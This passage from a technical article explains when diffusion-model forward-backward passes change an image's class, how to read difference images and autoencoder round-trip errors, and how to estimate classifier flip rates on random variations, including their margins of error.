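The paper explains the drop with artificial data that has a hierarchical structure, as images do. A leopard has a head and paws, the head has eyes and ears, and these have edges. Likewise, the Random Hierarchy Model replaces a class symbol with a string of s symbols, replaces each of these with another s symbols, and so on for L levels. The symbols at the last level stand for pixels. There are v possible symbols, and each has m alternative strings, chosen at random. No two symbols share a string, so mv of the v^s possible strings are valid, a fraction f = m/v^(s−1).

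For these data, Sclocchi and colleagues could calculate an ideal reverse process exactly, with no neural network. The calculation works upwards from the noisy symbols to the class. Suppose the noise leaves a probability p for the correct value of each symbol in a string. The correct string then has probability p^s, and all the wrong strings together have 1 − p^s. Only a share f of the wrong strings is valid, and the calculation discards the others. Averaged over the random rules, the probability of the correct symbol one level up is

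p′ = (p^s + f·c·(1−p^s)) / (p^s + f·(1−p^s))

where c = (m−1)/(mv−1) is the small chance that a wrong but valid string stands for the correct symbol anyway.

If p is 1 − δ, with δ small, the error one level up is about s·f·δ. When sf is below 1, the errors shrink at each level because the rules are strict enough for a symbol's neighbours to correct it. The class can then be nearly certain even when many details are not. When sf is above 1, the errors grow, and in a deep hierarchy even slight noise makes the class impossible to recover.

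The paper's main example has v = 32, m = 8, s = 2 and L = 10, so f is 0.25 and sf is 0.5. Setting p′ = p in the formula gives a threshold at p = 0.29. Near this threshold, a modest difference in noise at the bottom decides whether the class survives. If the noise leaves each correct bottom symbol with a probability of 0.35, applying the formula ten times gives 0.97 for the correct class. If it leaves 0.25, the result is 0.03, about the same as picking one of the 32 classes at random.

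Lower levels change more gradually because they have gone through fewer of these rounds. Details can also change while the class stays the same, since every symbol has m equivalent strings. Both results match the ImageNet experiment. However, the theory cannot predict the step at which photographs change class, because nobody knows the values of v, m and s that would describe them.

A threshold alone is weak evidence for a hierarchy. Sclocchi and colleagues repeated the experiment with data from two Gaussian clouds in 1,024 dimensions, which have classes but no hierarchy. The logits of a small network again dropped, at about 0.6T, but its inner layers dropped with them and the order never reversed. The reversal is therefore better evidence that photographs have a hierarchical structure.

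### Changes in larger and larger blocks

The hierarchy also implies that distant parts of an image should change together near the threshold. If a pass replaces the symbol for "head", the eyes, ears and nose beneath it all have to change. Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, calculated the distance over which such changes are correlated. In an infinitely deep hierarchy, this correlation length ξ grows without limit as the noise ε approaches its threshold ε*:

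ξ ∼ |ε − ε*|^(−ν)

The exponent ν depends on v, m and s. On either side of the threshold, the correlation length is shorter.

To test this on ImageNet, they used 344 photographs and 128 passes per photograph. They divided each image into a grid of 7 × 7 patches and described every patch with the activations of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. For each patch i, they measured the size of the change between photograph and variation. They then calculated the covariance C_ij, which is positive if patches i and j tend to change a lot in the same passes, and summarised all the pairs in one number:

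χ = Σ_ij C_ij / Σ_i C_ii

χ would be 1 if the 49 patches changed independently, and 6 if they always changed in blocks of six with equal changes within a block. In the experiment, χ rose to a peak at 0.6T to 0.7T and then fell. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, reports that average logit similarity drops at about the same point, near 0.6T.

Sclocchi and colleagues also analysed passes on random textures that have long-range correlations but no hierarchy. In those passes, the correlation length kept growing until t = T, so ordinary smoothness, the tendency of neighbouring pixels to be alike, does not explain the peak.

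Large connected areas that change together are a warning that a pass is close to the threshold, even if the image still shows the original class. In the ImageNet examples, passes with more noise added new objects or parts of objects, each covering a block of neighbouring patches.

These results partly contradict Ho, Jain and Abbeel, who concluded from face images that a high-noise pass preserves only large-scale features. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a feature. The follow-up paper acknowledges that noise destroys fine pixel patterns before coarse ones, but its "low-level" features include parts of objects, such as eyes and noses, which can remain after the image's class has changed.

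Kang and colleagues' chains of passes show the same reversal of the layers between steps 100 and 800. The results at step 400 were in between, with similarity declining faster in all layers than at step 100 and a smaller gap between the layers. The reversal also appears after a single pass, so it does not depend on errors that build up over a chain. It is slight at step 800 because similarity soon falls close to zero in every layer. Kang and colleagues left out ConvNeXt's final classification layer, but including it gave the same overall pattern.

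### Finer labels change sooner

How much noise an image can take also depends on how specific its label is. In *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, Khilar (2026) generated 320 images with a model trained on CIFAR-10, pausing each at 12 noise levels. From every paused image, Khilar restarted the reverse process 12 times with different random noise, which amounts to repeating the second half of a forward-backward pass. A separate classifier with 98.4% accuracy labelled the 46,080 results. Khilar counted a question as settled at a given noise level if, at that level and every lower one, at least 11 of the 12 restarts agreed with the image's final answer.

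Khilar found that whether an image showed a vehicle or an animal was settled at about twice the noise level at which it was settled which animal it showed. The ratio ranged from 1.75 to 2.5, depending on how strictly Khilar defined "settled". ImageNet has many closely related classes, including more than a hundred breeds of dog, so a variation of a terrier image may show another breed at a noise level where it would almost certainly still show a dog.

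A person's identity is an even finer label. Luzi and colleagues anonymised faces with Stable Diffusion at t/T = 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. They compared the faces using two face-recognition networks, VGG-Face and Facenet, which turn each face into a list of numbers. By default, two pictures count as different people if the distance between their lists exceeds 0.4. The distances grew with t/T, so the share of pairs counted as different people approached 100%. The variations could still show a person, which the prompt "picture of a person" encouraged, so a pass can replace the individual and keep the class. The 0.4 limit is a software setting, and people may start to see a different face at a lower or higher t/T than the networks do.

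For ordinary photographs, Luzi and colleagues used 40% of the steps on CIFAR-10, 30% on ImageNet and 25% on CIFAR-100, which is more noise than a test of small changes needs. They count an image as anonymised if an observer would guess that it shows a different object from the original. Such a variation can keep its label if the new object is of the same kind, such as a different car.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation*, give a formula for how often an ideal pass keeps the class. Suppose that, judging by the noisy image alone, the original belonged to class s with probability q_s. An ideal model draws the class of the variation from these same probabilities. The original and the variation are then two independent draws, and the probability that they agree is

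P(same class) = Σ_s q_s²

If a noisy image has a 90% chance of coming from one class and a 10% chance of coming from another, the original and regenerated images share a class with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. To keep label changes down to 1%, the more likely class must have a probability of about 99.5%, since 0.995² + 0.005² ≈ 0.99. At full noise, the probability of a shared class falls to 1/1,000 for 1,000 equally common classes.

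Actual passes may do worse than the formula predicts because neither the diffusion model nor the classifier that checks the result is perfect, as Liu and colleagues note. Khilar found that an older model on CIFAR-10 settled the class about 20% too late, at lower noise levels than its training data implied. Such a model would probably produce more label changes than predicted. A newer model matched its data much better, though it generated some classes too often and others too rarely.

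### Comparing noise levels between models

The fraction t/T cannot be compared between models with different β values. The evenly rising values in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* are known as a linear schedule. Another common choice is the cosine schedule, in which the signal share α falls roughly as cos²(πt/2T). The two schedules give very different signal shares at the same t/T:

| t/T | α, linear schedule | α, cosine schedule |
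|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.007 | 0.21 |

At T/2, the photograph keeps 28% of its contrast under the linear schedule and 71% under the cosine schedule. A cosine model reaches the linear schedule's T/2 noise level at about 0.82T. The result that ImageNet classes change near T/2 therefore applies to a model with a different schedule only after the steps are converted.

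Theory also ties the threshold to accumulated noise rather than to the step number. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) studies a type of diffusion model for black-and-white images of digits. There the classes separate at the step where

α²·Λ = 1

with α again the product of the factors (1 − β), and Λ a number that depends on the data. If a developer changes the schedule, the classes separate at a different step but at the same α.

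Within one space, such as the pixels of images of one size, α allows a fair comparison. It also connects the different scales that researchers use. Khilar leaves the image at full strength and adds noise with standard deviation σ, which corresponds to α = 1/(1 + σ²). Liu and colleagues mix (1 − t) parts of the image with t parts of noise, which gives

α = (1−t)² / ((1−t)² + t²)

A σ of 1 on the first scale and a t of 0.5 on the second both correspond to α = 0.5. These conversions assume that the models scale pixel values the same way, for example from −1 to 1.

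A large photograph can also still show its class at an α where a small one no longer does. Noise is independent from pixel to pixel, so averaging each block of 8 × 8 pixels reduces its standard deviation to an eighth. At α = 0.08, the noise is 3.4 times as strong relative to the image as it would be at α = 0.5. Shrinking a 256 × 256 photograph to 32 × 32 reduces this figure to about 0.4 and leaves most of the large shapes in place. A CIFAR-10 image is already 32 × 32, so it can't be shrunk as far without losing its large shapes.

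Calculations by Liu and colleagues agree with this. For two simple clusters of N × N pixel images, the class becomes hard to identify once the image's share of the mixture of image and noise, 1 − t, falls to about 1/N. In an ImageNet experiment, they also found that smaller crops lost their class information at lower noise levels.

Values of α are not comparable between latent and pixel-space models, because each number in the autoencoder's code affects a whole block of pixels, and the decoder determines how a change to that number looks. A tester has to compare the finished variations instead, for instance by measuring each one's LPIPS distance from its original.

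### The problem of using a classifier to find the threshold

Sclocchi and colleagues used a classifier, ConvNeXt, to find where the image changes class, so their result is partly circular for anyone who wants to test classifiers. If the picture still shows a dog but ConvNeXt classifies it as a wolf, the logits change just as they would if the dog had become a wolf. The drop near T/2 could therefore combine real changes of class with ConvNeXt's mistakes.

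Sclocchi and colleagues call the network's activations a "proxy" for the structure of images, and they suggest that future work extract the parts of a picture by other means. They also check the proxy in two ways. First, three versions of another network, ResNet, gave the same pattern, with a drop near T/2. Second, in the artificial data, where the true class is known, the exact calculation and the activations of a trained network produced similar curves. The second check is stronger because ConvNeXt and the ResNets were trained on the same photographs and may share mistakes. It shows that activations can track the real hierarchy, though only for data that the network classified with 99.2% accuracy.

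The follow-up experiment adds some independent support, since CLIP did not learn from ImageNet's labels and its patches still changed in the largest blocks at 0.6T to 0.7T. But CLIP is also a neural network and may also react to traces that the generator leaves in an image.

The answer can depend heavily on the measure used. In a second experiment, Khilar looked for the noise level at which the classifier's scores for two classes split into two separate groups. Compressing the scores with a mathematical function changed these noise levels by a median factor of 4.5, even though it changed none of the classifier's choices between the two classes. The order in which pairs of classes separated was much more stable, with a correlation of 0.96 between two different classifiers. Counting the final labels of repeated restarts avoids the problem of scale but still relies on a classifier to assign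 those labels.

Another approach measures how uncertain the class remains given the noisy image. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (2026) relates the growth of this uncertainty to how differently a diffusion model would denoise the same image for different classes. The generator's own estimates could therefore replace the classifier, but the generator's errors would then affect the measurement.

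The ImageNet threshold is reliable enough to rule out passes near T/2 with that model, since several networks all show a large change there. It cannot show whether a particular variation at step 100 has kept its label. A person needs to judge that, because if the tester used the classifier under test, every changed answer would count as a label change and the classifier could never fail.

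## How do difference images show whether a change is small and local?

At low noise, a photograph and its variation can look identical at a glance, so a person checking whether the label still fits may overlook a changed ear or a slight colour cast. A difference image reveals these changes by showing how much each pixel changed.

### Making a difference image

The original photograph and its variation have to line up pixel for pixel. Diffusion models accept only certain image sizes, so the tester should crop and resize the photograph once, before generating the variation, and use the result as the original from then on. The tester then subtracts the original from the variation, d = x′ − x, for every pixel and colour channel. Brightness levels run from 0 to 255, and many programs store them in a format without negative numbers, in which 60 − 65 gives 251. The tester should therefore convert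 the values to a format that allows negative numbers before subtracting.

Most differences are too small to see, so the tester multiplies them by a factor k. One common display, the absolute version, shows k·|d|, so black means no change. Another, the centred version, shows 128 + k·d, so mid-grey means no change, lighter pixels show where the picture became brighter, and darker pixels show where it became dimmer. The table works through both for a greyscale picture with three rows and four columns, using k = 10.

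| Row | Original | Variation | Difference d | Absolute, ×10 | Centred on grey, ×10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60, 60, 180, 180 | 62, 60, 176, 180 | +2, 0, −4, 0 | 20, 0, 40, 0 | 148, 128, 88, 128 |
| 2 | 60, 60, 180, 180 | 60, 65, 172, 181 | 0, +5, −8, +1 | 0, 50, 80, 10 | 128, 178, 48, 138 |
| 3 | 60, 60, 180, 180 | 60, 61, 177, 180 | 0, +1, −3, 0 | 0, 10, 30, 0 | 128, 138, 98, 128 |

The original has a sharp edge between a dark left half and a bright right half, and this edge is softer in the variation. The absolute difference image shows a bright band along the edge. The centred difference image also shows the direction of the change, with the dark side slightly brighter and the bright side slightly dimmer. The largest change is 8 levels, an L∞ size of 0.031. The squared differences add up to 120, which gives an L2 size of 11 levels (0.043) and a root-mean-square error of √(120/12)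 = 3.2 levels.

With an amplification factor of k = 10, the absolute version reaches full white at a change of 26 levels, and the centred version reaches its limit at about 13. All larger changes look alike. A caption should state the factor, and every image in a comparison should use the same one. Some software stretches each difference image to full brightness, so an image whose largest change is 2 levels looks as strong as one whose largest change is 200.

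The file format matters too, because JPEG compression alters fine detail. In *AEROBLADE*, Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024) tried to reproduce the results of DIRE, which uses difference images to detect generated images. DIRE labelled almost all images as generated, including real photographs. Ricker and colleagues suspect that DIRE's developers had saved the difference images of real photographs as JPEGs and those of generated images as lossless PNGs, so the detector had learned to recognise the format.

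### Reading the pattern

After a low-noise pass, the difference image is usually bright mainly along edges and in textured areas such as fur or grass, where the model has replaced details that the noise destroyed. Smooth areas such as the sky stay dark. A compact bright patch in the shape of an ear or a wheel means the model has altered part of an object, and the person judging the label should look there first.

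An even tint over the whole difference image indicates a colour shift. The tester can confirm it by averaging the signed differences in each colour channel. If every red value has risen by 5 levels, the red average is 5. Where texture has only been redrawn, the differences average close to zero because the gains and losses cancel. In the worked example the average is −0.5.

Misalignment produces a much stronger signal than its visual effect would suggest. If the tiny picture moves one pixel to the right, each row becomes 60, 60, 60, 180, and the third column changes by 120 levels. The root-mean-square error is 60 levels, 19 times that of the softened edge, although the picture has only shifted. In a photograph, a sideways shift gives objects a light outline on one side and a dark outline on the other, and leaves horizontal edges unmarked. Moving the variation back by a pixel should make these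 outlines disappear.

A shift of the whole image usually comes from a mistake in cropping or resizing. By the Bayes' rule argument for Boomerang, a candidate image becomes rapidly less likely as its squared pixel distance from the noisy image grows. An accurate pixel-space model will therefore almost never shift a whole detailed photograph at low noise, even though the shifted picture would look natural.

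A regular grid or evenly spaced dots in a difference image suggest that the autoencoder of a latent diffusion model produced the pattern. The original Stable Diffusion autoencoder has one code position for each block of 8 × 8 pixels, so a pattern that repeats every eight pixels probably comes from its decoder.

### The round-trip control

With a latent model, part of every difference image has nothing to do with the added noise. To measure that part, the tester encodes the photograph and decodes it again without noising the code. This round-trip control gives an image r, and the signed difference splits into two parts:

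x′ − x = (x′ − r) + (r − x)

The term r − x is the autoencoder's error, and x′ − r is the change that noising and denoising add. The split works only for signed differences, because absolute values do not add up this way. A pixel-space model has no autoencoder, so this control is unnecessary.

Developers usually report the size of the round-trip error as a peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. For pixel values between 0 and 1 and a mean squared error MSE, it is

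PSNR = −10·log₁₀(MSE)

A higher PSNR means a smaller error, and 20 decibels (dB) corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 0.1, or 25.5 levels. The figures below come from Stability AI's *Improved Autoencoders* for the original Stable Diffusion, *KVAE-3.0* (2026) for full-size photographs, *LoopVAE* (2026) for Stable Diffusion 3, and the *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) for the last three rows. COCO is a collection of everyday photographs. The errors in levels are converted from the average PSNR, so they are approximate.

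| Autoencoder | Photographs | PSNR (dB) | Error (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, original | COCO, 256 × 256 | 23.4 | 17 |
| FLUX.1-dev | COCO, full size | 29.9 | 8 |
| FLUX.2-dev | COCO, full size | 31.4 | 7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | ImageNet, 256 × 256 | 31.3 | 7 |
| DC-AE-sana | ImageNet, 256 × 256 | 24.8 | 15 |
| FLUX.1-dev | ImageNet, 256 × 256 | 32.8 | 6 |
| FLUX.2-dev | ImageNet, 256 × 256 | 34.3 | 5 |

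Before any noise is added, the original Stable Diffusion autoencoder has a typical error of about 17 levels, twice the largest change that the standard L∞ test on CIFAR-10 allows for any pixel value. Newer autoencoders are mostly better, but DC-AE-sana, which compresses images more strongly, is almost as inaccurate. The error also depends on the photographs. Stability AI reports 26.0 dB instead of 23.4 for the original autoencoder on pictures chosen for their visual appeal. A tester should therefore run the control on the photographs used in the test.

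The round-trip error also resembles what a low-noise pass would produce. Ricker and colleagues measured the complexity of 128 × 128 pixel patches by their file size after JPEG compression. In real photographs, the error rose with complexity, so it was largest in detailed areas. The 2024 paper *Detecting AutoEncoder is Enough to Catch LDM Generated Images* found that a round trip also changed a simple drawing of black and white shapes, adding many new colours and leaving far fewer pixels purely black or white.

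A round trip that looks good to a person can still affect a classifier. *Adapting Pretrained Vision-Language Foundational Models to Medical Imaging Domains* (2022) put chest X-rays through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, and people gave the results an average score of 4.51 out of 5, but a classifier's AUC for lung lesions fell from 0.766 to 0.728. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it. The tester should run the classifier on r as well as on x and x′. If its answer changes on r, the diffusion steps did not cause the change.

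The control has to start from the photograph, because a round trip applied to the variation would give too small an error. As Ricker and colleagues explain, an autoencoder's outputs lie in a restricted set of images, and a picture already in that set passes through almost unchanged. File format also affects the error. *Déjà VAE* (2026) found that JPEG originals change more than PNG images under every autoencoder tested, so all images in its experiments were saved in the same JPEG format before the round trip.

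### Three meanings of "local"

Researchers use "local" to mean that a change affects only one part of the frame, that it is small in pixel value, or that it leads to a nearby image on the manifold of natural images. A difference image shows which pixels changed and by how much, but not whether the result is natural. Crafted pixel noise is small in pixel value, but it covers the whole frame and leaves the manifold. A black square pasted onto a photograph affects only one part of the frame, but it is large in pixel value and also leaves the manifold. Slightly dimmer daylight changes the whole frame but stays on the manifold.

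Luzi and colleagues describe Boomerang as "local sampling", by which they mean that it samples images nearby on the manifold. They write that it takes account of geodesics, the shortest paths along the manifold, instead of only the straight-line distance between images. But if both are measured in pixel distance, a path along the manifold can never be shorter than the straight line between its ends. A one-pixel shift is far in pixel distance, so it is also far along the manifold by that measure. It is close only if distance is measured by how much the scene or camera position changes.

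A forward-backward pass can change any part of the picture, since the noise covers all of it. Liu and colleagues point out that denoising a patch of fur may require only the texture around it, but needing only local information doesn't limit the area the model changes. Luzi and colleagues acknowledge that Boomerang cannot remove chosen attributes of a picture while keeping others.

Confining a change to one region takes extra steps. In *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from a region the user has marked. They add noise to the photograph and calculate how small changes to the noisy image would affect the model's estimate of the clean one, separately inside and outside the region. They then choose a change that alters the inside and subtract the parts of it that would alter the outside. This calculation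 is approximate because it relies on the model responding almost linearly, so a difference image is still a useful check that the change stayed inside the region.

### What a difference image can miss

A change can alter the correct label even when it is too small to stand out. Suppose a classifier identifies the color of traffic lights, and a lamp covering 10 × 10 pixels of a 224 × 224 photograph changes from red to green. If its pixel values change by 100 levels, the root-mean-square error over the whole picture is 100·√(100/50,176) = 4.5 levels, which is less than the round-trip error of most autoencoders in the table. The difference image does show the lamp as a bright spot, but only a person can tell that this spot matters more than a brighter band of redrawn leaves.

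*Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues, shows the opposite case in its opening figure. Their method, DiffAttack, uses Stable Diffusion to make images that mislead classifiers. The figure compares a difference image from DiffAttack with those from three pixel-noise attacks on the same photograph. The DiffAttack difference has an L∞ size of 0.84, or 214 levels, compared with 0.063, or 16 levels, for each of the others. Chen and colleagues still judge the pixel noise easier to see. They describe the DiffAttack difference as full of "high-level semantic cues", meaning that it follows the content of the picture, while the others look like fine-grained noise.

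The figure is good evidence that L∞ size poorly predicts what people notice. It is weaker evidence of how much DiffAttack changes an image, because L∞ depends on a single pixel value, and a sharp edge that moves by one pixel can produce an L∞ of 0.84. The caption gives no amplification factor. The figure also has no round-trip control, so some of the visible difference may come from Stable Diffusion's autoencoder.

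No published test of classifiers on Boomerang variations appears to include difference images. In their main figures, Luzi and colleagues show photographs and variations side by side, so readers have to find the changes by eye. *Decision Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models* (2026) comes close to a test on Boomerang variations. It adds noise of a chosen strength to images to change ImageNet classifiers' predictions, but it searches for misleading noise instead of drawing it at random.

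### What other measures add

LPIPS compares the two images' activations in a neural network, so it can detect changes that pixel distances understate. Ricker and colleagues describe the calculation for VGG16, a network trained on ImageNet. LPIPS takes both images' activations at five layers, weights them with learned factors, and measures the L2 distance between them at each position. It then averages these distances over the image and adds up the results from the five layers. Leaving out the averaging gives a map of where the network responds differently to the two images, which is useful alongside the pixel difference map.

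Their detector uses the round-trip error to separate 1,000 real photographs from 1,000 generated pictures, and its performance depends heavily on how that error is measured. For pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.1, its average precision was 0.959 with LPIPS based on VGG16, 0.755 with LPIPS based on AlexNet, and 0.534 with mean squared error, where guessing would give about 0.5. A report that uses LPIPS should therefore name the network.

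LPIPS does not show what kind of change was made. In tests on 1,000 images, with attacks crafted against the network ResNet-50, Chen and colleagues report an average LPIPS of 0.137 for DiffAttack and 0.139 and 0.143 for two of the pixel-noise attacks in their figure. These averages are almost equal, but the difference images look completely different. Averages can also hide a few badly changed pictures. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) instead plots the whole distribution of L2 and LPIPS distances between clean images and their denoised versions.

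Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small windows of the two images:

SSIM = (2μμ′ + c₁)(2σ_xx′ + c₂) / ((μ² + μ′² + c₁)(σ² + σ′² + c₂))

Here μ and μ′ are the average brightness in the two windows, σ² and σ′² are the variances, and σ_xx′ is the covariance. The constants, usually c₁ = 6.5 and c₂ = 58.5 for pixel values up to 255, prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. If the tiny picture from the worked example counts as one window, the softened edge scores 0.999, brightening every pixel by 10 levels scores 0.997, and the one-pixel shift scores only 0.55. SSIM therefore changes little when brightness changes evenly but drops sharply when the images are misaligned. It can also stay high when medically important detail is lost, since the chest X-rays averaged 0.93 after the round trip that reduced the classifier's AUC.

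The measures can rank the same images differently. *KVAE-3.0* reports that its autoencoder has a better PSNR than FLUX.2-dev (32.2 against 31.4 dB) and a better SSIM (0.907 against 0.892), but a worse LPIPS (0.026 against 0.017). One reason is that blurring can improve scores on pixel measures. Stability AI retrained a decoder with more emphasis on mean squared error, which raised its PSNR from 23.8 to 24.5 dB but made its pictures smoother and its FID slightly worse.

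Feature distance compares a network's activations without LPIPS's adjustment to human judgement. In *Beyond Classification* (2025), the cosine similarity between an image's features before and after noising and denoising was 0.99 at low noise and about 0.60 at high noise. A classifier's accuracy was 94.9% on the original images, 95.5% after the low-noise pass and 80.6% after the high-noise pass. However, pixel noise crafted to fool the network reduced the similarity to 0.25 or less, so a low similarity can mean either that the picture has changed or that the network has been fooled.

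Features can also show where the content changed. In their experiment with CLIP, Sclocchi and colleagues marked in red every patch whose features had changed by more than a fixed amount. This map has only 49 patches, so it is much coarser than a pixel difference image. CLIP also combines information from across the picture, so a patch can be marked red when the real change is somewhere else.

A frequency spectrum separates a difference image into coarse and fine patterns. An even colour shift appears only at frequency zero, while a grid that repeats every eight pixels produces isolated peaks. The spectrum can also show losses that overall scores understate. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) trained classifiers on ImageNet photographs that had been encoded and decoded by Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder, then tested them on real photographs. Overall accuracy fell only from 73.0% to 70.5%,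 but accuracy on high frequencies alone fell from 51.6% to 37.6%.

Fine patterns such as whiskers and feathers also produce high frequencies, so high frequencies are not always noise. The usual plot of a spectrum also does not show where a change is, so a redrawn eye can look the same as an equal amount of redrawn grass.

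## How is a classifier tested on random variations, and how often does it change its answer?

To test a classifier on random variations, a tester runs it on a photograph and several variations of that photograph, then calculates the flip rate, which is the share of variations that change the classifier's answer. The tester doesn't select the variations for their effect on the classifier, so the flip rate estimates how often a typical small change alters the answer, though it can miss rare failures.

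### The steps of the test

1. Choose photographs at random from a set that the classifier did not see in training. They should resemble the pictures that the diffusion model learned from.
2. Fix the noise level. On a few separate photographs, draw variations at several levels, ask people to label them, and pick a level at which few labels change.
3. Draw K variations of each photograph and record the random seeds.
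4. Run the classifier on the originals, the variations and the controls, such as the round-trip image for a latent model.
5. Ask people to label the variations, and remove those that no longer show the original class.
6. Divide the number of flips by the number of remaining variations, and work out the margin of error.

The tester should fix the noise level before seeing any of the classifier's answers, so that they aren't tempted to pick the level with the most striking result. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) took a similar precaution in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* by choosing their settings on one set of inputs and confirming the main results on another.

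A tester can learn little about a photograph from a single variation, because the variation's details depend heavily on the random noise. Liu and Wei (2025), in *How Do Diffusion Models Improve Adversarial Robustness?*, measured this for CIFAR-10 images noised to step 100 of 1,000. They separately varied the images, with pixel noise of up to 8/255, and the diffusion model's random numbers. The random numbers accounted for about 170 times as much of the variance in the output as the pixel noise. A tester who records the random seeds can give a second classifier exactly the same variations, which makes the comparison fairer.

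Labelling every variation takes a lot of work, but people can label all the flips and a random sample of the rest. Suppose a test has 4,000 variations and 300 flips, and people find that 60 of the flips show a new class. If 1% of the sampled non-flips also show a new class, we can estimate that about 37 of all 3,700 non-flips do. The flip rate among variations that still show the original class is then 240/3,903, or 6.1%, instead of the raw 7.5%. The people who label the images should not see the classifier's answers.

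Comparing two people's labels for the same images can show how reliable the labels are. Lin and colleagues had two annotators label 200 product photos with crafted pixel noise and 100 clean ones. The annotators were at least as accurate on the noisy photos as on the clean ones, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The same check would work for diffusion variations.

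Computing time limits K. For a picture of a web page, Lin and colleagues needed 45.6 seconds per variation when they ran the diffusion network 200 times, and 1.05 seconds when they ran it four times. Generating 10,000 variations would take about 127 hours with the slower sampler and three with the faster one. The tested model lost no more accuracy with the faster sampler than with the slower one, within the margin of error.

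### The margin of error

A test with no flips does not show that the flip rate is zero. If the true rate for a photograph is p, the chance of seeing no flips in K independent variations is (1−p)^K. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/K) ≈ 3/K

If a classifier's answer doesn't flip on any of 20 random variations, we can be 95% confident only that the true flip rate is below about 14%. With no flips in 100 variations, the limit falls to 3%, and with none in 1,000, it falls to 0.3%. For other counts, the Clopper–Pearson method gives an exact interval. For example, three flips in 100 variations give a 95% interval of 0.6% to 8.5%.

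These formulas apply to variations of one photograph. Across many photographs, the variations are not independent, because some photographs flip easily and others never do. For N photographs with K variations each, the variance of the measured flip rate is

(V + W/K)/N

where V is the variance of the photographs' own flip rates p, and W is the average of p(1−p).

Suppose a tester makes 50 variations of each of 200 photographs. One photograph in ten lies near a class boundary, and the classifier's answer flips on half of its variations. The answer never flips on the other photographs, so the overall flip rate is 5%. If the tester treats all 10,000 variations as independent, the 95% margin is ±0.4 percentage points. With V = 0.0225 and W = 0.025, the formula gives the correct margin of ±2.1 points, about five times as wide.

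Drawing more variations of the same 200 photographs would barely reduce this margin. Using one variation of each of 10,000 photographs would reduce it to ±0.4 points, but the tester would learn little about any single photograph. A simple way to estimate the margin correctly is to resample whole photographs, keeping all the variations of each one together. Lin and colleagues resampled web pages and questions this way 10,000 times.

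### How many flips an ordinary error rate allows

No classifier is right about every photograph, so some flips are unavoidable. Let ε be the share of originals that the classifier gets wrong, ε′ the share of variations that it gets wrong, and δ the share of variations whose correct label differs from that of the original. If the classifier is right about both images and the label has not changed, the two answers must be the same. Every flip therefore involves an error on the original, an error on the variation, or a label change. The chance that at least one of these happens is no more than the sum of their chances:

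flip rate ≤ ε + ε′ + δ

If the generator is exact and the photographs follow the distribution it learned, the variations follow that distribution too, because of detailed balance. The classifier then has the same error rate on the photographs and the variations, so ε′ = ε. If that rate is 10% and the true label changes in 1% of cases, the classifier can change its answer on at most 10 + 10 + 1 = 21% of variations.

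The limit is lower if the tester uses only the photographs that the classifier gets right. A flip then requires an error on the variation or a label change. One or both of these occur in at most 11% of all cases, and the classifier gets 90% of the photographs right, so the limit is 0.11/0.90 = 12.2%.

If the same classifier flipped on 30% of variations of all photographs, exceeding the limit, ε′ would have to be at least 30 − 10 − 1 = 19%, almost twice its error rate on photographs. An exact generator could not cause this. The generator probably changes the images in a way not found in natural images, although the tester may also have chosen photographs unlike those that the generator learned from.

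### Label changes on the line

The toy dataset on a line shows how large δ can be. A pass turns a point x into x′ = α·x + √(1−α²)·ζ. Suppose that points above zero belong to one class and points below zero to another. The original and the variation are two standard normal numbers with correlation α, and the chance that they have opposite signs is

δ = arccos(α)/π

This gives 4.5% at α = 0.99 and 14.4% at α = 0.9. A perfect classifier would flip at these rates, and every flip would be correct. The rates are high because the points on this line are most common at the class boundary. Photographs seldom come close to the boundary between dogs and container ships, though they may often come close to the one between two similar terrier breeds.

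The line also shows that the limit on flips can be far above the actual rate. A classifier that puts the boundary at 0.25 instead of zero gets every point between 0 and 0.25 wrong, which is 9.9% of the data. At α = 0.99 the limit is about 24%, but the classifier flips only 4.4% of the time, slightly less often than the perfect one. Many variations of a misclassified point stay in the same stretch of the line and get the same wrong answer, so a low flip rate is evidence that a classifier is stable but not that it is accurate.

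### Accuracy on clean images after purification

Researchers rarely report flip rates for diffusion variations of photographs, but they often publish a closely related figure, the classifier's accuracy on clean images after purification. A purification defence adds noise to every image and then denoises it before classification, to remove any crafted pixel noise. Because clean images get the same treatment, this figure is the classifier's accuracy on random variations. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) calls it standard accuracy, as is usual.

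*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, the best-known defence of this kind, which uses a forward-backward pass at a low noise level. Liu and Wei repeated the measurement on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and the first 200 ImageNet validation images. Lin and colleagues reran a newer defence, Divide-and-Conquer, on 256 ImageNet photographs. This defence adds more noise to the regions that most strongly activate the network. The table converts each noise level to α with the linear schedule.

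| Photographs | Classifier | Noise level t/T | α | Accuracy after the pass | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 0.075 | 0.94 | 91.0% | Nie and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 89.0% | Nie and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 86.0% | Liu and Wei |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 0.125 | 0.85 | 88.2% | Nie and colleagues |
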